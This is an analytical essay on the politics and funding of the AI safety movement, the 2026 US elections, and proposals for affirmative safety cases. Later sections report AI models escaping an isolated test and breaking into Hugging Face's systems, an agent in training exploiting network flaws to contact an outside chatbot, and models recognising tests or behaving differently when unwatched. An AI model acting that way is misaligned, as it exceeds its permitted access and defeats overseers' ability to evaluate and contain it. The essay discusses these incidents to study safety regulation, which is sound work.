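Capture doesn't require everyone who supports a rule to be cynical. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained why with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and they gave politicians a moral argument to repeat in public. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day. Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear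 the technology, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if government rules protected a few approved companies from start-ups and free open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually get what they want. He also suspects that some apparent Baptists are bootleggers, because they earn a living by warning of doom.

Using Yandle's model, a critic can make both charges by attributing belief to some members of the coalition and interest to others. The model describes who supports a rule but doesn't show whether the rule is good. A ban on Sunday alcohol sales might have reduced drunkenness while it enriched bootleggers. The model also applies to a rule's opponents, since a venture capitalist with money in AI start-ups gains if the rule fails.

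Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns over the harms of automated decisions, makes almost the reverse accusation. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives talk about a larger danger in the future so that legislators pay less attention to discrimination and deepfakes now. Tobacco executives, by comparison, answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He points out that neither a 2016 US government document nor a 2021 European Commission document listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules.

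Sacks says the alarm leads to regulation, while Kayser-Bril says it prevents regulation. Both could be partly right if talk of extinction encouraged rules on the most capable models and discouraged rules on everything else. But Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly a sequence of events, with no document showing a plan. He thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. The European Union's AI Act also fits his theory badly, because worry about severe harm added to companies' duties. The final law, passed in 2024, included testing and transparency requirements that AI safety advocates had championed, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

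A milder suspicion is common among people who want regulation. The New Republic's summary of Noah (2026), *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The money and the staff

Critics are right that the movement is rich, and it is quickly getting richer. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it was on track for more than $1 billion, with $352 million in August alone, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. There are now too few people to give the money away. *AI safety is extremely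 bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that the organisation closed one grant programme because it needed the programme's staff for other work.

Other donors are much smaller than Coefficient Giving. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview directed more than $60 million in grants in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and that Macroscopic planned to give $100 million in 2026. A researcher who loses favour with Coefficient Giving therefore has few other sources of comparable funding, which is a reason to worry about conformity even if nobody tells grantees what to conclude.

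Much of this money pays for laboratory research, which is not political campaigning. Landau-Taylor lists smaller sums for policy. He counts about $15 million from Open Philanthropy to small AI policy organisations in 2024, and $10.5 million in 2023 to RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, a longtime effective altruist, could decide how to spend the RAND grant.

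Open Philanthropy has also paid for people to work in government. Its *Technology Policy Fellowship* offered full funding for six or twelve months in federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks, starting in 2022. The first class had 15 fellows, who worked on AI or biosecurity. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that by October 2023 Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington, some of whom were already taking part in negotiations over AI legislation. Bordelon warned that a focus on apocalypse might crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

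A nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service placed these fellows under an arrangement that US law has allowed since 1970. Horizon said that its programme did not pursue particular policy goals and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which fits poorly with Krishnan's picture of a lobby allied with the left. Even without screening, a fellowship that advertises for people interested in AI risk will mostly attract people who take the risk seriously. Their influence may also last, since every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*,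 a page that invites donors to support Horizon.

All this is good evidence that the movement pursues power in an organised way. But donors to a successful charity for a rare disease would also pay for research, train specialists and place sympathetic people in health departments. Nobody would conclude that the disease was imaginary, though a health minister might reasonably ask who was paying those people.

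### The 2026 elections

People with a financial interest in AI funded both sides of the campaign for the November 2026 congressional elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups linked to the industry. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

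Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei personally gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections. The condition limits less than it seems to, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigns.

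The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and was running for Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

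After that, both networks grew cautious. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

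Public First also had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). In Alabama it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, but he lost in November to the Democrat Shomari Figures. Nationally, Democrats won control of Congress, and committees that favoured faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

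Voters often could not have told from the advertising that AI was at stake. A committee funded by AI money praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another advertisement in Texas called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found both among more than 300 online video campaigns. Andreessen's money therefore supported the kind of quiet influence he had accused bootleggers of seeking.

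Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That is a lot for one industry, but only about 2% of the $3.69 billion in outside spending on congressional races that Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) counted in federal filings.

The spending also tests Kayser-Bril's theory. If talk of catastrophe were a strategy that served the whole industry, its leading donors would presumably support candidates who took catastrophe seriously. Instead, a network funded by OpenAI's president and the industry's best-known investors spent millions to defeat one such candidate. Anthropic might still see an advantage in regulation that its competitors do not. The evidence fits a charge against one company, like Sacks's, better than it fits a plot by all of them.

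### Whether only an elite wants restrictions

Voters' opposition to data centres in autumn 2026 suggests that the demand for restrictions, at least on the buildings where AI runs, does not come only from donors and the people they pay. A Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cited in September found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. The votes are stronger evidence than the poll, because a town that turns away a data centre may lose jobs and tax revenue, while people risk nothing by answering a pollster.

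But people who oppose a nearby data centre may never have thought about whether a developer should have to show that its model is safe. Most of Gallup's respondents gave environmental damage and quality of life as their reasons. The Ada Lovelace Institute's latest biennial survey of the British public is more relevant. In it, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, as Transformer reported. These respondents want some regulation, but that could mean anything from labels on chatbots to licences for frontier models.

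The organised movement has few rank-and-file activists. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful systems, has said that its protests are often very small because people who understand the issue tend not to like protesting. Many people want AI restrained, for many different reasons, but the specific proposals about frontier models come from a much smaller group of specialists, as detailed proposals about bank capital or drug trials usually do.

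### Replies to both charges

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the charge that the movement is driven by interest. He is a long-standing member of the Rationalists, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, and he helped write *AI 2027*. He says that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, citing a 2024 survey of AI researchers. Two of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have campaigned on the danger since 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried.

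Some of Alexander's witnesses gave warnings that went against their own financial interest in the companies they left. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and, Alexander thinks, probably gave up millions.

Alexander also shows that some executives were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei discussed the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped competing organisations could cooperate. He helped found Anthropic eight years after the 2013 discussion, so he could hardly have been planning to protect it then.

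This refutes the theory that Amodei invented the danger to raise Anthropic's share price. He may still choose policies that happen to suit the company, as people with sincere beliefs often do. Alexander also overstates how independent some of his experts are. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to give his warnings. Alexander claims that people inside the companies are no more likely than others to raise the alarm, but he supports this mainly with a list of individuals, which doesn't show the rate in either group.

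The 2013 discussion also supports the critics who blame ideology, because it shows that Amodei was in Yudkowsky's circle long before he ran a company, as Landau-Taylor and Petti would expect. Alexander's evidence counts heavily against the charge that the movement is driven by interest, but it somewhat supports the charge that it is driven by ideology.

Amodei replied to Sacks in a statement on 21 October 2025. He complained of "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies and said he agreed with Vice President JD Vance about maximising helpful uses of AI while minimising harmful ones, Nolan reported. This was a diplomatic reply to a White House official, but it does little to rebut a charge of self-interest. Anthropic's record is more informative, because it was the only major AI company to back SB 53, a California law that requires leading developers to be more open about safety. The law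 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it burdens Anthropic and spares most start-ups. A company trying to crush small competitors would have wanted a different law. But Anthropic might still gain if the rules hurt a large rival more than itself, or if customers came to see it as the responsible choice.

David Karpf, who writes a newsletter about technology and politics, accepts that the believers are sincere but doesn't think their sincerity should impress anyone. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf 2026), he says that the warnings are more than marketing. But he thinks nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, which he compares to Scientology, and that its members have talked one another into extreme conclusions. He calls them ideologues with almost unlimited resources.

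Karpf overstates how much of the movement's membership comes from Rationalism. Hinton and Bengio did not, and *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier 2024) describes a community spread across countries and professions, whose concerns are shared by computer scientists, lawyers and some biologists. Karpf also says that Rationalists want the industry to regulate itself, perhaps with governments enforcing what its leaders agree, whereas Landau-Taylor says they want onerous government regulation. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and the existence of Public First count against Karpf on this point.

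Karpf's politics differ from those of the other critics. He wants the AI industry to slow down and supports local fights against data centres as a way to do it. He would have favoured strong regulation under a President Kamala Harris, but doesn't trust the Trump administration to write it. So a critic can reject the movement's beliefs and distrust its members while wanting more restraint on AI than many of them do.

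### How much a motive can show

A speaker's bad motive does not prove a claim false. Whether a model can help someone make a virus, for example, does not depend on who is asking or who pays them. But motives matter when outsiders have to take a claim on trust. A reader cannot examine an unreleased model, or check how an Anthropic scientist arrived at a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Elementary probability shows how much the speaker's motives matter in such cases.

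Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. The listener then hears a warning. The odds should change by this factor:

P(warning if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning if it is not)

If an expert with nothing to gain would give a warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not, hearing the warning multiplies a listener's odds that the danger is real by 4. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, and the probability rises from 10% to about 31%. If the speaker profits from alarm and would give the warning 60% of the time even without any danger, the odds are multiplied by only 1.33, and the probability rises to about 13%. If the speaker would give the warning in any case, the probability stays at 10%.

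A bad motive can make testimony worthless as evidence, but it does not normally make the claim less likely than it was before the testimony. If someone shows that Anthropic would warn of catastrophe whatever its researchers found, people have a reason to ignore Anthropic's warnings, but not to think that AI is safe. Likewise, if an investor with billions in AI would call it safe whether or not it was, his assurance is not evidence that it is safe.

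Interest and ideology are different reasons to discount what AI safety advocates say. If advocates stand to gain from their claims, they may not believe them. Resignations like Kokotajlo's are good evidence that they do, because few people give up a fortune for a claim they know to be false. But resignations don't show that the belief is true, since people committed to a false ideology also make sacrifices for it.

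Shared ideology misleads people most when they judge a claim by how many experts agree with it. If four experts reach the same view independently, and each one's warning multiplies the odds by 4, the odds rise by a factor of 256 and the probability goes from 10% to about 97%. If all four adopted the view from the same teacher, the last three warnings add nothing to the first, and the probability rises only to 31%. Real experts fall somewhere between, since they read one another's work but also do their own. Karpf's complaint about a closed community therefore deserves an answer even from people who find his comparison with Scientology unfair. For the same reason, agreement from Hinton and Bengio, whose careers began elsewhere, adds more evidence than agreement from another graduate of the same fellowships.

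Frazier argues that the community deserves attention because some of its members understand the technology best and have the most to lose from heavy regulation. The claim about losses is right for employees whose shares might fall. It is less clear for the owners of a leading company, who might lose from a strict rule or gain from one that kept competitors out.

Motives matter little for evidence that other people can reproduce. If a researcher funded by Coefficient Giving publishes an experiment in which a model deceives its users, and a sceptical laboratory gets the same result with the same method, the funder's motives are no longer relevant. Motives matter most for private estimates and for tests that only the developer can run. A government that shares Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic therefore has a reason to demand access to the company's models and records, so that it doesn't have to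 rely on the company's word.

### The argument against a mass movement

Some people who share the movement's aims worry about what it will become if it seeks popular support. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that useful safety policies change too fast for a mass campaign. A movement built around a pause at the abilities of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would already have been unworkable when he wrote. He argues that its members also couldn't tell whether they were winning, because a lower risk of extinction is invisible. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits and still keep to their goal.

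He expects people with other concerns to take over such a movement. Few people join because of complicated arguments about loss of control, so organisers would have to recruit through fears about jobs, inequality, the environment or large technology companies. Those causes are easier to explain and could displace the original one. The data-centre votes of 2026 partly support his prediction, since the most successful popular opposition to AI so far has been about land, water and noise as much as about the technology.

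Leicht also worries about the movement's credibility. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. He thinks they did so because they believed the opposition was genuine, with conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn among its leaders. If donors had visibly organised that opposition, supporters of the proposal could have dismissed it as astroturfing, a paid campaign made to look spontaneous. He writes that Trump administration officials were already tracking AI safety money and discounting advice they could trace to the major funders. A reckless protest group could also discredit careful researchers, especially if they shared donors.

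Others in the movement think he is too pessimistic. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that a pause was already popular and that his group's job was to turn that popularity into action. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, said that technical experts underestimate the public. She added that disruptive protest can help moderates. Insulate Britain made itself unpopular by blocking roads, but it drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes.

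Leicht would rather see small organisations with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. He wants them to represent real constituencies, and accepts that they would give the wider safety agenda "cloud cover and political muscle". He thinks the public would not identify them mainly with AI safety, so scandals in one place would do less harm elsewhere. Krishnan could quote that passage to support his own accusation.

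## The case for requiring evidence of safety

People who want AI developers to show that their systems are safe usually begin by pointing to other industries. A manufacturer can't deliver a new type of airliner until it has shown an aviation authority that the design meets the safety rules. Reactor builders, drug companies and the engineers who sign bridge plans have similar duties. Passengers, patients and drivers don't have to prove that these products are dangerous. Defenders think the same approach should apply to the most capable AI systems.

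### Ordinary practice in dangerous industries

The standards in these fields are strict, but they allow some risk. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) cites US nuclear regulators, who want designers to show that a reactor's core should suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. For large airliners, authorities require any type of failure that would destroy the aircraft to be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

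No manufacturer could establish the airliner figure by flying, because by the rule of three that would take three billion hours without such a failure, or decades of flying by all the world's airliners. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the aircraft's systems. Suppose an aircraft can land safely with any one of its three hydraulic systems, and each system fails about once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, or a billion, hours. Checking that a single system fails no more than once in 1,000 hours takes only a few thousand hours of testing.

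Defenders also argue that the maker should produce the evidence because it knows most about the product. An AI developer has the model, the training data and the results of its own tests, while an agency or an injured person would have to extract them from the company. Requiring the public to prove danger also gives companies a reason not to look for it, because tests could produce evidence against them. Under the US chemicals law of 1976, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency needed some evidence of risk before it could order tests, so a manufacturer that knew little about its chemical was often safer from regulation than one that had studied it.

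The comparison with other industries has limits. Airliners carried passengers for years before authorities wrote today's standards, and much of what those standards contain was learned from crashes. This is the learning by trial and error that Adam Thierer defends. Engineers also know how often a hydraulic pump fails because thousands of pumps have been in service, and nobody has comparable records for AI models. Most products go on sale without anyone's approval, so the comparison persuades only people who already think a frontier model is more like an airliner than a word processor. But governments of different parties have long put the burden of proof on the makers of dangerous products, so asking for the same in AI is not in itself a sign of ideology.

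### Harms that no court can repair

The main alternative is after-the-fact liability, which gives a company a reason to prevent harm by making it pay for harm. This stops working when the company can't pay. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *H* the harm it would do and *A* everything the company owns. Society's expected loss is *p* × *H*, but the company's is only

*p* × min(*H*, *A*)

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and a safeguard costing $2 billion would remove the danger. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $50 billion, so it is well worth buying. But the company can lose at most the $50 billion it owns, so the safeguard saves it only $500 million in expected liability. A company that cared only about money would do without it.

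Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers set premiums from records of past losses, and no insurer could pay $5 trillion. In the most extreme case, human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. The company's executives would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful that the formula leaves out. But each of them would collect a large share of the profits from success while bearing only a tiny share of humanity's loss from a catastrophe.

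Some scholars go further and treat human extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, call this argument theoretically sound but doubt that it settles much about AI. They point out that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it, and that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both the possible gains and losses are infinite, the expected value of releasing a system is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

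Liability begins to fail as soon as the possible harm exceeds what the company owns, so defenders don't need to assume infinite harm. But this also means their argument covers only some of the movement's concerns. If a hiring program discriminates against women, for example, the rejected applicants can sue, and the employer can usually pay.

### Affirmative safety

Wasil and colleagues turn these arguments into a procedure for AI systems capable enough to endanger a whole society. A regulator first lists the kinds of harm it wants to control and sets the highest acceptable probability for each. In their example, the limit is 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control and for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for a large increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They offer these numbers only as illustrations and give no time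 period, which would matter a great deal in a real law. If the limit applied to each model separately and companies released 50 such models a year, the yearly risk of losing control could reach 1 in 2,000.

The developer then has to show that it stays below every limit. It can present evidence about the model's behaviour, such as the results of attempts to provoke dangerous answers, and about the model's internal workings. To test how well the developer's researchers understand those workings, Wasil and colleagues suggest giving them a set of models that behave identically in testing, some of which would disregard instructions if they inferred that they weren't being watched. The researchers would have to identify these by looking inside the models. The developer can also offer evidence from how it built the model, ideally a mathematical proof that the design keeps within certain bounds.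 It can also present evidence about the company, including how it protects the model from theft, whether its staff take safety seriously and what it would do in an emergency.

A regulatory body reviews all of this. If it finds the risk unacceptable, development and release stop until the developer can manage the risk. A company might therefore have to stop work on a model it never planned to sell.

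This is strong precaution, but the developer has to meet a stated limit, which is much less demanding than ruling out every theoretical harm. The larger difficulty is that a developer could have offered little evidence in 2024. The paper concedes that no study of models' internal workings had yet produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety, and that few formal guarantees existed for frontier models.

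### How a safety case works and how it fails

A developer would present its argument in a safety case, a document that engineers in nuclear power and other industries have long used. A safety case contains a claim, an argument for it and evidence for each step. For an AI model, the developer might argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that people can trust it not to try. Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and two colleagues described these approaches in *Safety Cases* (2024).

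Suppose a town library wants an AI assistant to answer readers' questions and renew their loans. The librarians worry that it will tell one reader what another has borrowed, but the supplier claims this will happen in fewer than one conversation in a million.

The supplier argues that two barriers would both have to fail. The model refuses to discuss other people's loans, and a separate program checks the reader's card number before releasing any record. If each barrier fails at most once in 1,000 conversations, and the failures are independent, both will fail in at most one conversation in a million. The supplier tests each barrier 3,000 times without a failure, which by the rule of three supports the figure of one in 1,000. So 6,000 trials support a claim that would take three million trials to test directly.

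That saving depends on the barriers failing independently, which the supplier has not tested. Suppose that in one conversation in 10,000, somebody types in a relative's card number. The program accepts the number, the model treats the user as the relative, and both barriers fail at once. The true rate of disclosure is then about 100 times the rate the supplier claimed, and 3,000 trials have roughly a three-in-four chance of missing the problem.

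The evidence is also weak if the model can recognise a test. If the supplier gave all its invented readers names like Test Reader 14, a model that was careful only with such readers would pass every trial. Wasil and colleagues cite a real example. In March 2024 an Anthropic employee described hiding a sentence about pizza toppings in a long collection of documents and asking the company's Claude 3 Opus model to find it. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there to check whether it was paying attention. More trials of the same kind don't help if the model recognises them, because they measure only how it behaves when it expects a test.

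Someone also has to judge the case. If the supplier pays the reviewer and will also choose next year's, the reviewer has a reason to ask few questions about independence. Even aviation has had this problem. US authorities let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that Boeing's safety analysis had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond to a fault.

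### OpenAI's version

OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in autumn 2026, after its models escaped an isolated test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, should continue without structured safety documents. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because models become more complex with each new level of ability.

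OpenAI then published the procedure on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it doesn't think training can yet guarantee good behaviour. The model's own behaviour matters more once employees or customers are using it.

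One of these layers had failed two months earlier, on 20 September, when an AI agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also tests models on replayed records of employees' coding work, which should be harder for a model to tell from real use than an invented exercise.

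The weakest part is that OpenAI judges its own evidence of safety. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management may reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)), but the group and the committee were still in place in November. That month OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They can publish their findings, though OpenAI may remove confidential details and ask for delays. So the company still sets the standard, supplies the evidence and decides whether it is good enough. In *Affirmative safety*, a regulator would set the standard and make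 the decision.

OpenAI has sometimes decided against its own commercial interest. In September it abandoned the release of a new model because of safety concerns (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The education writer Downes, in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI's proposal is certainly vague about which safeguards would be sufficient.

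But the principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, and Brockman is an unlikely supporter of it. He was among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, the network that campaigned for light regulation in the 2026 elections. His support counts against the idea that only believers in a doctrine want developers to show safety first. David Sacks might answer that OpenAI would benefit from a standard that only the largest companies can meet.

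### Stronger and weaker demands

The strongest well-known demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A developer with excellent evidence could still fail the first condition, because a substantial minority of scientists could prevent a consensus. The second condition is openly political, because it makes the decision depend on people's values as well as on research. But the ban would cover only systems far more capable than people, so it would not affect ordinary chatbots.

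The same institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only when "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". They also wanted new safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal law that would put the burden of proof on the developer. This too is strong precaution. Unlike *Affirmative safety*, the letter would require a developer to show that a system did good as well as that it did little harm.

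Developers' own safety policies are milder. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that these policies commit companies to halting development if a worrying ability appears before they have suitable protections. Under such a policy, a company may continue unless its tests reveal a problem, whereas affirmative safety requires it to show first that the risk is low.

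The weakest demands are for tests and disclosure. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for common rules on transparency and for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. The company has also supported a California bill on independent safety assessments, while asking Congress for mandatory national rules (OpenAI). A law that required only tests and disclosure would let a developer release a model even after publishing alarming results. The critics' complaint about proving safety first is therefore accurate about the two public appeals and affirmative safety, but not about demands for tests and disclosure.

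### Whether anyone can measure the risk

The critics' best objection is that nobody can measure the risk that a safety case is supposed to limit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described methods for assessing the risk of general-purpose AI as "too nascent for good quantitative analysis". Bengio led that report, so the admission came from the defenders' side. OpenAI's remarks about aviation and nuclear power suggest that the problem remained in 2026.

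An invented number can also do harm by making people feel safe. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while its engineers said about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Wasil and colleagues use the same 1 in 100,000 figure as their example for the worst AI dangers. A regulator could easily receive a safety case full of invented figures like the managers'.

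Defenders answer that ignorance is itself a reason for caution. Wasil and colleagues quote Feynman's warning that a fault nobody fully understands may turn out worse the next time, even if it has done no damage so far. They treat poor understanding of a system as a source of risk, so a developer that can't estimate a danger has failed to show that it is small. Defenders can add that aviation also started without good measurements, and that companies developed them partly because authorities kept asking for them.

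Some safety cases also don't require estimating a probability. If a model can't complete even the easy early steps of making a virus, its developer can reasonably argue that it won't help anyone with the whole task. Developers could make that argument about the weaker models of a few years ago, but they lose it as models improve. They then have to rely on safeguards, whose failure rates are hard to know when clever people are trying to defeat them.

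The defenders' answer succeeds only in part. It shows that a government can reasonably ask for tests, security measures and a written argument before anyone can calculate the risk, since all of these can reveal a problem. It doesn't justify a numerical limit of 1 in 100,000. Nobody can now show whether the risk from a highly capable model is above or below that limit, so whoever has the burden of proof will lose. If the developer has that burden and the regulator takes the number literally, the limit works as a ban. If the regulator accepts a persuasive argument instead, the outcome depends on the regulator's judgement, and the number adds very little. A person may still favour a ban because the possible harm is so large, but should then defend it as a ban rather than as a limit on risk.

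### Preparing to regulate

In April 2026, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock proposed an intermediate course in which governments avoid restricting AI development for now but prepare to regulate it well if that becomes necessary. They assume that AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what dangers it would bring. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build.

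They think that leaving everything to the market would be a mistake even for people who dislike regulation, because a government that waits for an obvious danger will legislate hastily and badly. But they reject strong precaution. Every revolutionary technology carries some risk, so the strictest version of the precautionary principle would prohibit revolutionary AI for the foreseeable future. Officials are also poor at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

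Most of the measures they recommend would give the government information. Developers would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones privately. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, which never took effect, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Independent auditors would later check whether companies kept to their own safety plans. Employees could warn an agency about a serious danger even if nobody had broken a law, as US railway workers already can. Governments would also evaluate models, help companies protect them from theft and hire many more experts.

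Supporters of requiring evidence of safety want rules that officials can update quickly, because fixed thresholds can become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

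The word "radical" refers to the money. Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, the 5% chance that it works would justify its cost a thousand times over. This is close to the argument from infinite loss, which they resist when others use it to support restrictions. In both arguments, the stakes are so large that a small probability justifies almost any sacrifice. They avoid the inconsistency only by treating lost innovation as a serious harm and public spending as a trivial one.

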